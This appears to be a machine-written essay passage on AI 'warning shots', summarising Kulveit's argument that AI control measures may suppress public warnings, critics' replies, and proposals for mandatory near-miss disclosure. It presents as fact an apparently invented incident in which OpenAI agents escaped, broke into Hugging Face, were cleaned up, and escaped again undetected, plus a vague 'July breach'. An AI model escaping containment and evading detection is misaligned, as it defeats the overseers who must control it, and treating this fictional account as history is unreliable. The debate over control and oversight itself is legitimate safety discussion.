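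People can also take a near miss as reassurance, as with the Cold War's false alarms. A company can present the incident as proof that its safeguards work, or promise better ones if they failed. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* complains of a prominent group who dismiss the July breach as a mere engineering failure. It compares them to people who say that of course dragons will burn down the town if nobody chains them properly. The group has a point, because better safeguards would have helped in July. But that is an argument for continuing to build more powerful AI only if safeguards improve as fast as the AI does.

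### Whether to prevent the small disasters

Jan Kulveit argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that preventing small disasters might have a hidden downside if people respond only to visible harm. *AI control* means using monitoring, restricted access and similar measures to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Kulveit thinks that in most cases where control would stop such a model, the rest of society would have stopped it anyway and got a useful warning in the process. When a company stops the model internally, he expects the public to hear only something vague about safety systems working as designed.

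He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every ten years but not those that come every fifty. People feel safe and build houses closer to the river, so the large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also points out that aviation became safe partly because fatal accidents forced governments to act, even where experts already knew about the problem.

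A critic in the comments accepted that the concern was real but thought control still did more good than harm. Many of the most dangerous things a misaligned model could do would be invisible from outside, such as sabotaging safety research or running unmonitored copies of itself inside the company. If the company didn't catch the model doing these things, no one would. The critic also doubted that a model would kill many people before it had a plausible chance of taking over. If the critic is right, removing controls would produce few useful warnings and increase the risk of catastrophe.

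The critic added that someone who welcomed moderate disasters as warnings should also want companies to publish the weights of very powerful AI, since this would cause many such disasters. The expected death toll would be very high, a weakened humanity would be easier to overpower, and nobody could recall the weights if governments later decided to slow down.

OpenAI's experience supports Kulveit on one important point, since the company paused only after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, staff had spotted an earlier escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again, undetected, two days later. The pause may have had as much to do with publicity as with harm, however. Hugging Face had its own records and had already announced the breach, so OpenAI could not have handled the matter quietly. A rule that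 made companies publish serious near misses, with enough detail for outsiders to check, could create much of the same pressure without a victim, and seems a far better answer to Kulveit's concern than weaker controls.

Another commenter objected to relying on harm on moral grounds, writing that it seems "naïvely evil to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe." Kulveit replied that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots. The commenter answered that Kulveit still seemed to favour letting them happen, and that this meant withholding help from people in danger because of mistakes those people were expected to make later.

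The commenter allowed that letting a catastrophe happen might sometimes be right if stopping it made extinction more likely, but thought there should be a strong presumption against such reasoning. That presumption is sensible because the deaths would be real, while the benefit would depend on people blaming AI, choosing a halt, enforcing it and using the time well. Anyone who wants a halt for other reasons will also find it easy to overestimate the chance that all of this happens.

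The objection is weaker against a researcher choosing what to work on. Someone with a measure that would save lives now should use it. But a researcher with ten years to work may reasonably prefer a method that could contain much stronger systems to one that would only hide the failures of weak ones. The researcher wouldn't be abandoning anyone they could readily have saved.

Hoping for a disaster may also be unnecessary. *Warning shots*, a 2026 blog post, calls the hope "grim" and argues that people can understand the danger without one. It argues that AI differs from most hazards because a single incident could kill everyone, including the politicians who would otherwise wait for public outcry. The post's best historical example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. The example offers limited encouragement, because those governments responded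 by building the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union later both claimed to want complete disarmament, but they never agreed on the details.

One reader of the post objected that most people change their beliefs about such things only when something affects them emotionally. The reader added that a warning could be visceral without being real, and suggested detailed scenarios, films and a video game. Researchers can also stage demonstrations in which officials watch an actual model misbehave where it cannot hurt anyone.
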